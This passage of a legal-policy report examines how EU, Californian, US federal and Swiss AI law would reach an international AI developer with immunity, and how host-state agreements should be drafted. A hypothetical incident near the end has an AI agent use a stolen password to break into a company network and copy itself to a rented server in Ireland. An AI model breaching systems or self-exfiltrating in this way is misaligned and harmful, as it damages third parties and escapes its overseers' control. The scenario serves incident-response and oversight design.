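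The organization would have a weaker defence if it supplied a finished assistant. Putting a system into service includes supplying it directly to a user for the first time, and the definition does not mention commercial activity. Under recital 97, the model inside the assistant would also count as placed on the market. If the organization supplied only the weights and each ministry built its own system, it would matter much more whether the supply was a commercial activity.

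The organization also could not describe the supply as internal use on the ground that governments jointly own and run it. It has a legal personality separate from its members, so a French ministry is a different body. The Act would probably apply, along with all the duties in the table, including the duty to give ministries the information they need to build on the model.

The Act's military exclusion would cover the assistant if the members used it only for defence. If the organization supplied only members outside the EU, the Act's duties for AI models would probably not apply, because it would not have put a model on the EU market. The Act might still apply to the assistant if people in the EU used its output.

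#### A model licensed to companies in the EU

Once the organization licenses the model to a bank in Frankfurt or a software firm in Lyon, the Act clearly covers the organization, because it has developed a general-purpose model and supplied it on the EU market for payment. The research exclusions no longer apply to the released model, even though the licence income pays for science.

All the duties in the table would apply. If the organization had its seat outside the EU, in Geneva for example, it would also have to appoint an authorised representative in the EU before releasing the model. The companies would also have duties when they built systems on the model. If the software firm used it in a tool for screening job applicants, which the Act treats as a high-risk use, the firm would be the provider of that tool and would need information about the model from the organization to meet its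 obligations.

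## Could AI laws be enforced against such a developer?

Suppose a treaty-created developer licenses its model to a bank in Frankfurt, so the AI Act clearly applies, but never tests the model for dangerous capabilities. Immunity and inviolability would make it very hard for the Commission to examine the model on the developer's servers or to collect a fine. The EU would have more success with the companies that use the model and with the member states that founded the developer.

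### From a letter to a fine

The Commission would normally start by asking for information. *Article 91*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, allows it to request the technical documentation that a provider must keep and anything else it needs to judge compliance. Immunity does not prevent the Commission from making this request, and the organization could choose to answer. But if it did not, nobody could seize the documents from its inviolable archives, and the Commission's only sanction would be a fine.

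If the answers are inadequate, or to investigate a systemic risk, the AI Office can evaluate the model under *Article 92* of the EU AI Act. The European Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure and lets evaluators ask for the source code, the weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission may also require the developer to switch off logs that would record what the evaluators do.

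Inviolability would block most of this without the organization's consent, because its servers are on its premises and the weights are its property. Members outside the EU might also object to evaluators who could alter a running model and leave no record. But the Commission does not need consent to test a model that is on sale. It could buy the same access as any customer, though it would see only the version with the safety filters on and could not check how the organization had trained it.

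Article 93 of the EU AI Act allows the European Commission to request that a provider comply, reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. In urgent cases, a 2026 regulation allows an interim order that keeps a model off the market for an apparent breach before formal proceedings begin. Immunity as broad as CERN's in Switzerland would probably protect a treaty-created developer from such an order wherever the treaty applied. The order could still work in practice, because lawyers for customers such as banks would be reluctant to let them keep using a model that the Commission had declared unlawful to supply.

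Before imposing a fine, the last step in enforcement, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of no more than 50 pages. It has five years from the end of the breach to impose the fine. Each step in its investigation restarts that period, generally up to ten years in total. Once the decision is final, the Commission has another five years to collect the fine, either itself or through a member state.

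Immunity would matter most when the Commission tried to collect a fine. The EU's treaties let it enforce a fine through the civil courts of the country where the debtor has assets. If the organization's money were in a Paris bank, a French court would have to decide whether a bailiff could seize it despite France's promise of immunity from execution. The organization could ask the Court of Justice to cancel the fine, but it might hesitate to sue in a court whose authority over it was in dispute.

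### Turnover without sales

The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*. It is unclear what counts as turnover for an organization funded mainly by its members' contributions. EU merger law defines turnover as income from selling goods and services. Contributions to a general budget would not count under that definition, because members pay them to support the organization and not to buy a particular product.

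Suppose the developer receives €2 billion in contributions and €100 million in licence fees. If only the fees count as turnover, 3 per cent is €3 million, so the maximum fine is the fixed sum of €15 million. If the contributions count too, the maximum is €63 million. The percentage exceeds the fixed sum only when turnover is above €500 million. If members receive an AI assistant in return for their contributions, the Commission might argue that the contributions are payments. That argument would be more convincing if each member's contribution depended on how much it used the assistant.

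The organization could not avoid the percentage merely by showing that it was not a business, because Article 101 does not limit the percentage to undertakings. In EU competition law, an undertaking is a body engaged in economic activity. For other breaches of the Act, the percentage applies only "if the offender is an undertaking", as Hannes Snellman's *Chapter XII* records.

A fine of €15 million would be less than 1 per cent of this developer's budget, and its members would probably end up paying it. The Act sets lower limits for the EU's own institutions, where a similar problem arises. The European Data Protection Supervisor can fine them up to €1.5 million for prohibited practices and €750,000 for other breaches (*Article 100*, artificialintelligenceact.eu). Those limits would not apply to a separate international organization, but it could cite them to argue that a large fine was disproportionate.

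### Testing Veber's argument

Veber's argument that immunity prevents enforcement of the AI Act is strong for the World Food Programme, because the UN's 1946 convention protects the programme and delivering food aid is plainly part of its official function. Three differences make the argument weaker for a new AI developer.

Kuner expected immunity to block the GDPR because national authorities and courts enforce it, but the Commission itself enforces the EU's rules on general-purpose AI models. That reasoning still applies to a French bailiff collecting an AI fine, but not to a decision that the Commission adopts in Brussels and the Court of Justice reviews in Luxembourg. France's promise of immunity does not automatically bind the EU, and Kuner found no rule of international law on how states' promises of immunity affect a supranational body they belong to.

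The organization could reply that the EU must interpret its law in light of its members' international obligations. The Court of Justice accepted this in *Intertanko* (2008), a ship-pollution case. But it also refused to test the validity of an EU directive against a shipping convention that every member state had joined, because the EU itself had not joined. A treaty signed by all 27 member states would therefore influence how the Court read the AI Act without necessarily overriding it.

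Selling models is also further from an official function than delivering food. Veber explains that some lawyers limit an organization's immunity to what its functions require, while others treat organizations like states, which in many countries have no immunity for commercial acts. On either view, immunity is harder to claim for a licence sold to a Frankfurt bank than for research done for the members. The treaty's wording could settle the question, since many agreements grant immunity with no exception for commercial acts.

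The Court of Justice has not treated international status as a complete defence either. In *SAT Fluggesellschaft v Eurocontrol* (1994), an airline refused to pay charges to Eurocontrol, an international organization for air traffic control, and accused it of breaking EU competition law. Eurocontrol objected to the Court's jurisdiction, but the Court ruled on the question and found that competition law did not apply, because controlling airspace is a public task and not an economic activity. A developer with paying customers would find it hard to argue that its work is not an economic activity.

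Veber accepts that it is unclear how the Court would rule on immunity. Immunity would probably protect a new developer from forced entry and the seizure of its assets in states that had granted it. It is much less certain that immunity would prevent the Commission from ruling that the developer had broken the Act.

### The companies, members and money within reach

A software firm in Lyon that builds a product on the model has no immunity. National market surveillance authorities can demand the firm's documents, data sets and source code, order corrections and impose penalties, according to the European Commission's *Market surveillance authorities under AI Act*. But they supervise AI systems, and a product does not automatically break the law because the developer of the underlying model did. An authority would have to show that the firm's own product was dangerous or failed to meet the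 requirements that apply to it.

The developer's silence could help prove that. Once the rules for high-risk systems applied, a firm selling a job-screening tool might have to switch suppliers if it could not get the information it needed about the developer's model. That would put commercial pressure on the developer, much as data-protection law already does through cloud companies.

An organization might try to avoid the Act by supplying its model only outside the EU and forbidding its use in the EU. If a customer then built the model into a product and sold it in the EU anyway, the customer would become the provider of the model, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. The law firm Freshfields reads the Commission's guidelines the same way. The Commission could fine the customer, but the customer might have neither the training records nor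 the ability to fix the model. If the organization had not clearly excluded EU use, it would remain the provider.

If the developer had its seat outside the EU and appointed a private firm as its EU representative, the Commission could send information requests to that firm. But Article 101 provides for fines on providers, so the representative would be more useful as a source of documents than as a substitute defendant.

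A contractor that runs the developer's data centre is easier to inspect than the developer, but mostly under laws that are not about AI. French authorities could enforce labour, electrical and environmental rules against a French operator. Under the AI Act, hosting the servers does not by itself make a company the provider of a model, and the weights might remain inviolable even when the contractor holds them. A French authority would find it easier to obtain the contractor's own invoices and electricity records, which could help to show how much computing power the developer had used.

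If the EU were a member of the organization, it could also press for compliance from inside. Its vote on the governing council would have little effect if other members could always outvote it, but the founders could require the EU's agreement on some subjects, as ITER's founders required Euratom's on safety law. The EU could also influence the organization through funding. It could fairly easily attach conditions to voluntary grants, but withholding a contribution required by the founding treaty might breach that treaty.

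Membership would also give the EU a conflict of interest, because the Commission would be regulating an organization that the EU partly owned and funded. If the EU supplied 40 per cent of the budget, it might in effect pay €6 million of a €15 million fine.

### Could EU states exempt the developer by treaty?

EU states can create international organizations without making the EU a member. But they cannot use a treaty to escape EU rules, and since the 1970s the Court of Justice has also limited the treaties they may make in fields where the EU has legislated.

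The leading case, *Commission v Council* (1971), concerned the European Road Transport Agreement (ERTA) on lorry crews' working hours. Six member states were negotiating it with other countries after the European Community, the EU's forerunner, had adopted its own regulation on the same subject. The Court held that once the Community had common rules, its members could no longer take on obligations to other countries that affected those rules, even if they acted together. It still allowed the states to finish this agreement, because the negotiations had begun under an earlier division of powers and a late change might have wrecked the talks.

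Article 3(2) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) now gives the EU exclusive power to conclude an agreement that may "affect common rules or alter their scope". The EU applied this to AI in April 2026, when it joined an AI convention drawn up by the Council of Europe, a separate human-rights organization. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026) states that only the EU should become a party, because the convention and the AI Act largely cover the same ground.

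Under the decision, the EU seeks 27 votes in the convention's governing conference, and if it cannot get them, the Commission should propose authorising the member states to join as well. The decision also calls for a separate assessment of each future AI agreement. The member states would therefore not be barred from joining a treaty that founded a developer just because the treaty concerned AI.

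The states could probably conclude a treaty alone if it only set up a laboratory, divided the costs and appointed a director, because the rules for selling AI in the EU would stay the same. They would need authorisation from the EU to include a clause exempting the laboratory's models from the AI Act, because that would change the Act's scope. Leaving out non-EU countries would not avoid this requirement, because the Court said in *Pringle* (2012) that the rule also covers agreements among member states. The Court nevertheless upheld the treaty in that case, which created the eurozone's bailout fund, an international organization with broad immunity.

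A broad grant of immunity is a harder case because it leaves the Act's duties in place but makes them difficult to enforce. The states could point out that they have granted immunity to international organizations for decades. That is a good defence of ordinary immunity for research and administration, but a much weaker one for immunity that covers selling AI models in competition with companies that must obey the Act.

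If the states included an unlawful exemption anyway, the Commission could take them to the Court of Justice, where they have no immunity. The Court could order them to remove the conflict and impose financial penalties if they did not. In 2002, it similarly found that Germany and several other members had infringed the EU's exclusive powers through aviation agreements with the United States. The Commission may therefore find it much easier to sue France or Germany than the developer itself.

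#### Older treaties and treaties made by the EU

Article 351 TFEU protects a member state's obligations to non-EU countries under treaties it concluded before 1958 or, if it joined later, before its accession. France and Germany could invoke it for CERN's 1953 convention, but not for a treaty creating a developer in 2027. Adding an AI laboratory to CERN might not solve this, because in the German aviation case the Court treated substantial amendments to an old agreement as new commitments, which Article 351 did not cover.

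If the EU itself concluded the treaty creating the developer, a clearly worded exemption in that treaty could override the AI Act. Under Article 216(2) TFEU, treaties concluded by the EU bind its institutions and member states. The Court has held that they rank above ordinary EU legislation, including regulations such as the AI Act, but below the EU's own founding treaties. The European Parliament would probably have to consent to the treaty, as it did for the Council of Europe convention in March 2026. EU lawmakers could also exempt the developer by amending the Act.

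Even the EU could not give away fundamental rights in this way. The Court established this limit in the case of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman whose assets the EU froze because he was on a UN sanctions list. It annulled the EU measure as it applied to him, even though the measure carried out a Security Council decision, because nobody had told him the evidence against him or given him a proper chance to contest it.

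Under *Kadi*, an exemption from the AI Act would be vulnerable to legal challenge if it left a person harmed by the model with no effective remedy. The reasonable alternatives required in *Waite and Kennedy*, such as an independent tribunal open to outsiders, would help protect the exemption. *Kadi* does not require the Act to apply to every developer, because most of the Act's detailed duties are not fundamental rights.

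The founders would have to design that tribunal carefully. In *Achmea* (2018), the Court rejected an arbitration clause in an investment treaty between the Netherlands and Slovakia because arbitrators could rule on EU law but could not refer questions to the Court. If the developer's treaty applied the AI Act but sent every dispute about it to private arbitrators, the Court could object for the same reason.

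#### Three ways to found the developer

| | EU states alone | EU states together with the EU | Seat in Switzerland, without EU membership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the treaty override the AI Act? | No | Yes, if fundamental rights remain protected | No |
| Does the promised immunity bind the EU's institutions? | Not automatically | Yes, as a party to the treaty | Not automatically |
| What could the EU still do? | Sue the states and act against EU companies that use the model | Use its vote, its funding and any powers it kept | Act against EU companies that use the model, and sue any EU states that agreed to an unlawful exemption |

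A Swiss seat would put the servers and bank accounts beyond the reach of courts in the EU, and the Commission could not count on Swiss courts to collect its fine. But the Act applies to foreign providers that supply the EU market, so it would still cover models the developer sold there. French and German founders would also remain bound by EU law. If the site crossed into France, as CERN's does, the organization would need a second agreement on immunity and would again have assets in the EU.

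Of these routes, only founding the developer together with the EU could produce a secure exemption. But an unconditional exemption is also least likely this way, because the EU would have to agree to weaken its own law. States acting without the EU would have fewer parties to satisfy, but their treaty would be more open to challenge.

### California

The wording of California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, probably covers international organizations. *California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) defines a "frontier developer" as a person who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the threshold at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The law's definitions do not include "person", but an organization with its own legal personality ordinarily is one. American courts often presume that the word excludes sovereign governments, but an international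 organization is not a sovereign government.

Every frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a new model, and must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. Large developers must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. They must send the Office summaries of any assessments of the risks from their internal use of their models, normally every three months.

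A developer counts as large if it and its affiliates had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous year. An organization funded by contributions could argue that it had almost no revenues, just as it could argue under the AI Act that it had almost no turnover. But "gross revenues" is broader than "turnover" and could more easily include contributions. If contributions did not count, the developer would escape the strongest duties however capable its models were.

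California's Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, so immunity would matter in California too. A 1945 federal law gives immunity to international organizations that the United States takes part in and the president has designated. In *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2019), the US Supreme Court held that this is the same immunity foreign governments have, which does not cover many commercial activities. It might well not cover selling model access to Californian companies. A developer that the United States had not joined would not have even this limited immunity.

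### The pending federal bills

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) lists three serious proposals before Congress in early December 2026: the SAFE AI Act, which is a discussion draft, and two bills, the MONITOR Act and the revised FRONTIER Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, so SB 53 would remain in force. MONITOR would impose the strictest rule on release, requiring a developer to get the government's approval first.

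Whether the federal bills would reach an international organization depends on how Congress finally defines a developer. Their supporters have mainly had companies in mind. When Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced the original FRONTIER Act in July, Franklin said it focused on a "handful of companies" (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Its duties varied with the developer's size. If size meant revenue, an organization funded by contributions could again fall into a category with lighter duties, or into none.

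Congress would have more freedom than California to limit the organization's immunity. Under the US constitution, federal treaties and statutes override state law, and a later federal statute can override an earlier treaty in domestic law. The United States would still be in breach of the treaty under international law. A licensing law such as MONITOR could also work without being enforced against the organization itself, if it barred American cloud companies from offering unapproved models.

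### Switzerland

Switzerland has chosen a lighter approach than the EU's AI Act. In February 2025 its government decided to ratify the Council of Europe's AI convention and to change Swiss law mainly sector by sector. It asked officials to prepare a draft law for consultation by the end of 2026.

The convention would not apply to the developer directly, because it obliges the states that join, and the EU, to control AI use by their public authorities and by private actors, and an international organization is neither. Swiss lawmakers could still extend their own rules to such an organization, but they excluded organizations with immunity from their data protection act, which suggests that they might not. A developer in Geneva might therefore face no general Swiss AI law, unless Switzerland made compliance with certain rules a condition of hosting it.

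## Writing the host-state arrangement for an AI developer

The host state and the founders of a treaty-created developer should settle, before they sign the headquarters agreement, which laws will bind the developer, because either side can block a change afterwards. Two of the most detailed proposals for a joint AI project do not address this question.

### What the published proposals cover

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a treaty body that would be the only institution in the world allowed to train advanced AI. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do most work people do.) It would work at one highly secure site in a neutral country, perhaps Singapore, on computers cut off from the internet. The paper does not discuss the site's immunities or which local laws would apply there.

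The plan would still depend on the host state's law. Scientists would sign secrecy agreements and could be imprisoned for breaking them, but an international organization does not normally have criminal courts or prisons, so the host state would have to create the offence and prosecute it. Unless the treaty made an exception, the same offence could also stop an engineer from warning the host's authorities about a failed safety test. Hausenloy and colleagues mention a network of fewer than ten laboratories as an alternative, which could mean negotiating with several host states.

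The research organization Forethought went further and drafted a treaty in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a tentative note. The draft is modelled on Intelsat, which governments founded in 1964 to run a global satellite network. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the votes and host half the computing power, and the leaders of all nine founding members would have access to "kill switches" for the data centres. The policy on when to train more capable models would need a two-thirds majority. The draft has no clause on host-state law.

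The project Forethought proposes would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, to develop the AI. Contractors normally lack immunity, so American regulators could supervise the company doing the training even if they could not enter the organization's offices. Forethought also suggests that governments could speed up construction by waiving environmental restrictions. The resulting environmental harm would fall on neighbours who have no vote in the project.

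In *Building CERN for AI*, a Centre for Future Generations blueprint, Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues (2025) preferred an EU joint undertaking, a body the EU sets up for research with public and private partners. They thought an intergovernmental organization like CERN would take too long to create, whereas the EU's supercomputing undertaking began work ten months after it was proposed. EU law binds a joint undertaking from the start, so this choice avoids much of the argument about whether the AI Act applies. The drawback is that non-EU members such as Britain or Canada would be joining an EU body.

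Governments have since chosen another EU legal form. On 2 December 2026, seven states and the European Commission launched the European Future AI Initiative, a non-profit laboratory, according to Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026). They plan to establish it as a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium (EDIC), a legal entity under EU law much like the consortium that runs the neutron source in Lund. Bertuzzi's *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning* (2026) reported that its location was undecided in February. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* says it is expected to start in the second quarter of 2027.

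The laboratory will have just over €1 billion at first, while Petropoulos and colleagues wanted €30 to €35 billion over three years. The participating countries also plan to give it 100 million hours of AI chip time a year, equivalent to about 11,400 chips running continuously. Because it will be an EU consortium, it should not need an arrangement like CERN's or ITER's.

Other plans leave the legal form more open. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) cites both CERN and Airbus as precedents for a multinational partnership, but CERN is an international organization with legal immunity and Airbus is a company under ordinary law. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) compares a US-led project to the Joint Strike Fighter, an aircraft programme with one lead contractor, and suggests a site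 near an international city, as CERN is near Geneva. Founders can mostly rely on existing law if they choose a company or an EU consortium, but if they choose an international organization, they have to write their own rules on how host-state law applies.

### Four tests for choosing the rules

For each field, the drafters can use four tests to decide whether the organization should submit to host-state law, have an outside authority recognise its own rules as equivalent, or follow only its internal rules.

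The drafters should start by asking how far harm could spread beyond the site. If a bad rule would hurt only the organization and its staff, internal rules may be enough, provided that staff can go to an independent tribunal. If it could also hurt neighbours, customers or strangers, someone outside the organization needs to check the rules.

To check equivalence, reviewers need an agreed outside standard, such as the national laws against which France and Switzerland judge CERN's radiation rules. Without one, a finding of equivalence may reflect only the reviewers' favourable impression of what they read.

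The choice between submission and recognition then depends partly on the host regulator's expertise. Submission works well if the regulator already supervises similar facilities, since its inspectors know what to look for. A regulator without that experience might approve everything or block harmless work, so the organization would do better under rules that specialists have reviewed.

The number of host states matters most when one activity crosses a border. Two countries cannot sensibly apply different safety rules to a single training run, which is a reason to have one set of rules that both recognise. Each can still apply its own fire code to the building on its side.

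When these tests conflict, the possible harm should matter most. A missing standard or an inexperienced regulator makes outside review harder, but neither is a good reason to skip it if people outside the organization could be badly hurt.

The clause for each field should name the law or rules that apply, who may inspect, who may stop work and who settles disputes. Two gaps in existing agreements are easy to fill. ITER's treaty lists the fields in which French law applies but leaves data protection uncertain, so a new agreement should add that local law applies unless something displaces it. CERN's radiation agreement has no provision for a refusal to recognise a rule. A new agreement could require the organization to keep using the last recognised rule or, if there is none, not to begin the activity.

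### A seat in Geneva and a data centre in France

Suppose twenty states and the EU set up a developer with its seat in Geneva and a 200-megawatt data centre in France. It employs 600 staff, 150 of them at the data centre, and its contractors employ 1,500 people, nearly all in France. It uses its models for its own research and licenses them to companies in the EU, so the AI Act covers the models it licenses.

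| Field | Outside standard | Regulators' expertise | Host states involved | Reach of harm | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building and electrical safety | Detailed national codes | Strong | One for each building | Neighbours and fire crews | Submission to the law where the building stands |
| Environment | Legal limits and permit conditions | Strong | Mainly France | The surrounding area | Submission |
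| Staff | General principles that the ILO tribunal applies | Limited for an international civil service | Two | Mostly inside | Internal rules alone, with submission on physical safety |
| Contractors' workers | National labour law | Strong | Mainly France | Workers and nearby staff | Submission, with a right of entry for inspectors |
| Personal data | The GDPR and Swiss law | Strong | Two | People anywhere | Recognition through an adequacy decision |
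| Model safety | Partial and disputed | Still developing | Two | Anywhere | Recognition by a joint panel, with hold points |

Building and electrical safety is the easiest area to leave to host-state law. A data centre has large transformers, batteries and tanks of diesel for its backup generators, all of which French inspectors know from other sites. The organization has no special knowledge of this equipment that would justify writing its own code, so it should consent in advance to their visits, including unannounced ones, as ITER did.

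The environmental clause is important even though the staff would be small, because the data centre would use so much electricity. It would use about 1,750 gigawatt-hours a year at full power, 36 per cent more than CERN used in 2024. Even if that electricity were as clean as CERN's, generating it would cause about 91,000 tonnes of emissions a year. France should attach lasting conditions on power, water and noise to its planning approval, and the agreement should state that the organization's immunity does not reduce its duty to follow them.

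Founders may fear that France will later tighten the rules to put pressure on the project. The agreement can subject the organization only to laws of general application, so that it must follow a new noise limit for all data centres but not one that France wrote only for this site.

Staff rules need less outside control, since a dispute over promotion does not endanger people living nearby. The organization can write its own staff regulations and accept the jurisdiction of the ILO tribunal. But French and Swiss rules should still protect staff from physical danger, and any employee should be able to report a serious safety problem to a named outside authority.

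French labour law already covers the contractors' workers, but the agreement needs to add a standing right for labour inspectors to enter the site and stop dangerous work. The data centre lies entirely in France, so it does not need CERN's system for cross-border contracts.

The European Patent Organisation received its adequacy decision four years after adopting its data-protection rules. The developer should expect a similar wait, so it needs interim contract terms that its European suppliers can accept. It should also let outsiders use its data-protection complaints procedure from the first day, because most of the people in its training data will never have worked there.

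### Model safety without an agreed limit

The nearest equivalent in AI law to a legal limit on radiation doses is a threshold for the number of arithmetic operations used in training, but there is no agreement on where to set it. Hausenloy and colleagues suggested 10²⁴ and Forethought suggested 10²⁷, while the AI Act uses 10²⁵ and California uses 10²⁶.

These thresholds identify models that deserve attention, but they don't measure how dangerous a model is. As developers learn to build better models with less computing, the same threshold also corresponds to more capable models, which is why Hausenloy and colleagues expected to lower theirs over time.

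The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models is the best current candidate for a benchmark, partly because a regulator, the AI Office, already works with it. Petropoulos and colleagues wanted their laboratory to have the kind of safety framework that an earlier draft of the code prescribed. However, the code largely leaves each developer to define how much risk is acceptable, so two developers could follow it carefully and reach opposite decisions about the same model. Members outside the EU might also resist a standard that the EU can revise without them.

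Petropoulos and colleagues also suggested building on the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which they considered the most advanced in early 2025. The frameworks contain useful detail on what to test and when to add protection, but they would make a poor legal standard. If a company weakened its own framework, the treaty organization's obligations would weaken too.

Some proposals set goals instead. Hausenloy and colleagues would require proof that a model is safe before the project builds a more capable one. Nobody knows how to prove this for a general-purpose model, so the rule would either halt the project or become meaningless. Under Forethought's draft, a model counts as safe after extensive testing to "minimize" the risk of losing control of it, but the draft sets no threshold for a reviewer to apply. Its definition of security, that nobody can steal the model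 even with a state-level cyberattack, is more useful because outside experts can at least test it by trying to steal a dummy file.

Another approach is to estimate the risk directly. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends a monitoring team, separate from the people who manage the risks, that would estimate the probability of catastrophe at each stage of development. These estimates could help managers notice a rising risk. A legal limit based on them would have the same weakness as the risk estimates for CERN's collider, which were only as reliable as the arguments behind them.

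The most workable benchmark is probably the code of practice as a procedural minimum, plus a short list of requirements that outsiders can check. For example, the organization could be required to show in an unannounced drill that it can halt every running copy of a model within 15 minutes. It could also be required to give outside evaluators the same access as its own researchers, for at least 30 days, and to test models only where they have no route to the internet. The agents that escaped in 2026 evidently had such a route.

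A model could pass these checks and still be unsafe, so the arrangement should add hold points before the organization starts its largest training runs, first uses a new model internally, or releases one. Recognition should expire after a year, because tests that are demanding for one generation of models may be easy for the next.

In the invented case, a five-member panel makes these decisions. France, Switzerland and the EU each appoint one member, and the other founders appoint two. No member may work for the organization. The panel would need full-time technical staff, perhaps on loan from national AI safety institutes. Petropoulos and colleagues noted that Britain's institute had recruited well while the EU's AI Office had struggled to attract technical talent. An international body could eventually replace the panel. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI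 control call* that the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission had called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and raised the possibility of an international oversight body.

### An agent reaches outside systems

At 2.10 on a Sunday morning, an AI agent that runs experiments in the French data centre finds a misconfigured internet connection. It uses a stolen password to enter the network of a software company in Lyon.

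**Within the first hour.** The monitoring system alerts the duty safety officer, who cuts the outside connection, stops the agent and suspends the training run it was working on. The internal rules let her do this without asking the Director-General, and forbid anyone to punish her if the alarm proves false. By 3.10 she must tell the Director-General, the panel, the French and Swiss cybersecurity agencies and the company in Lyon, even though she does not yet know how much damage the agent has done.

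In the second hour, the logs show that the agent rented a server in Ireland and copied part of its own software there. Shutting down the French data centre does not stop that copy, and neither France nor the panel has authority in Ireland. The hosting company can shut the server down, but its lawyers may hesitate to approve deleting software that could be the inviolable property of an international organization. The arrangement should remove this doubt by consenting in advance to any hosting company isolating escaped software and preserving a sealed copy as evidence.

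In hour four, two panel inspectors and two experts from the French cybersecurity agency arrive at the data centre. The organization has consented in advance to such visits after any incident that affects outsiders. The team may read the logs, question staff and watch the systems, but may not copy the weights or search unrelated files. The French police still need the Director-General's permission to enter, but they can begin investigating at the company in Lyon, which has no immunity, and question the contractor that set up the connection.

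At hour eight, the Director-General believes the fault is fixed and wants to resume training. Any two panel members can order a stop of up to 72 hours, and two of them do. If the panel had not answered within two hours of the first alert, the French agency could have ordered a 24-hour stop. The organization may challenge the panel's order before an arbitrator, but the stop remains in force during the challenge. At UN headquarters, the organization's own rule applies while a dispute is pending. That is reasonable for shop opening hours but would be risky for an agent that has just broken into a company.

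**By hour 24**, the organization sends a written report to the panel, both host states and the AI Office. The arrangement requires this report whether or not the AI Act applies. If the incident puts people's data at risk, the company in Lyon must separately notify the French data protection authority under the GDPR, normally within 72 hours of learning of the breach.

The first stop expires at hour 80. The full panel can extend it by majority vote for 30 days at a time, and must publish its reasons, leaving out details that would help an attacker. The company can claim compensation through arbitration, which the organization has agreed to, and the organization is insured against such claims.

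If the agreement had contained only a general duty to cooperate, France could have asked for all of this but would have needed the organization's consent, probably while its managers were still arguing about what had happened.

### Would one host control a shared project?

Members who pay for a project may object to giving France so much influence over it. France could delay a permit, restrict the electricity supply or order the project to stop work just before a release that a French company feared. Chatham House argues that CERN's immunities and direct government funding insulate it from political pressure, and a joint AI project would lose some of that insulation by submitting to its host.

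The developer could also gain too much power over its host. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a global AI project could become powerful compared with a single member state. A small host might find it hard to refuse anything to an organization with more advanced AI than its own government has. The same paper notes that if an agreement cannot end until a particular state joins the project, that state gains considerable influence over how long the agreement lasts. A host with the only suitable site and power supply would have similar leverage.

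Moving the developer to a neutral country, as Hausenloy and colleagues suggest, would only give the leverage to a different state. Spreading the data centres across several countries works better. Forethought also proposes encrypting the model's weights and dividing them among the founding members, so that six of the nine would have to agree before anyone could use them. A host could still switch off the electricity, but it could not seize a working model. However, Forethought's plan does not list stopping a training run as a major decision, so the United States could apparently decide the matter alone with its 52 per cent of the votes.

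Intelsat's early rules offer a more precise way to share control. The United States began with about 60 per cent of the votes, but fourteen kinds of important decision also needed 12.5 per cent from other members, as Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains. For some of these, including budgets and launches, the extra share fell to 8.5 per cent if members had not agreed after 60 days, so the European members could not block a decision indefinitely. The founders also promised to renegotiate, and the permanent agreements of 1973 capped the American share at 40 per cent.

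An AI project could adopt the time limit on a host's objections for planning or budgets. It should not set one for hold points, because a safety problem does not go away after 60 days. A promise to renegotiate after five years would suit both kinds of rule, since the technology changes too quickly for any rule to last.

The objection is a good reason not to let a French ministry decide alone whether a model is safe. It is much weaker against the panel, on which France has one seat in five, and against a 24-hour emergency stop. It has little force against ordinary fire and electrical rules, which a French company next door would also have to follow.

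### Signs that the arrangement is failing

Some of these have already appeared at existing organizations, and none proves failure by itself:

- The panel approves every hold point on the first request and asks no written questions.
- Outsiders discover incidents before the organization reports them.
- The organization keeps using a safety rule after its recognition has expired, while both sides describe the renewal as a formality.
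- Managers move risky work to a contractor, a rented server or a country that the agreement does not cover.
- The organization changes how it measures a target shortly before it would have missed it.
- Panel members or their staff regularly leave for well-paid jobs at the organization.
- Employees report problems to journalists instead of the named authority, or those who use the official channel lose their jobs.
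- The host state relaxes conditions whenever the organization mentions expanding elsewhere.
- Nobody has tested the emergency stop since the opening ceremony.
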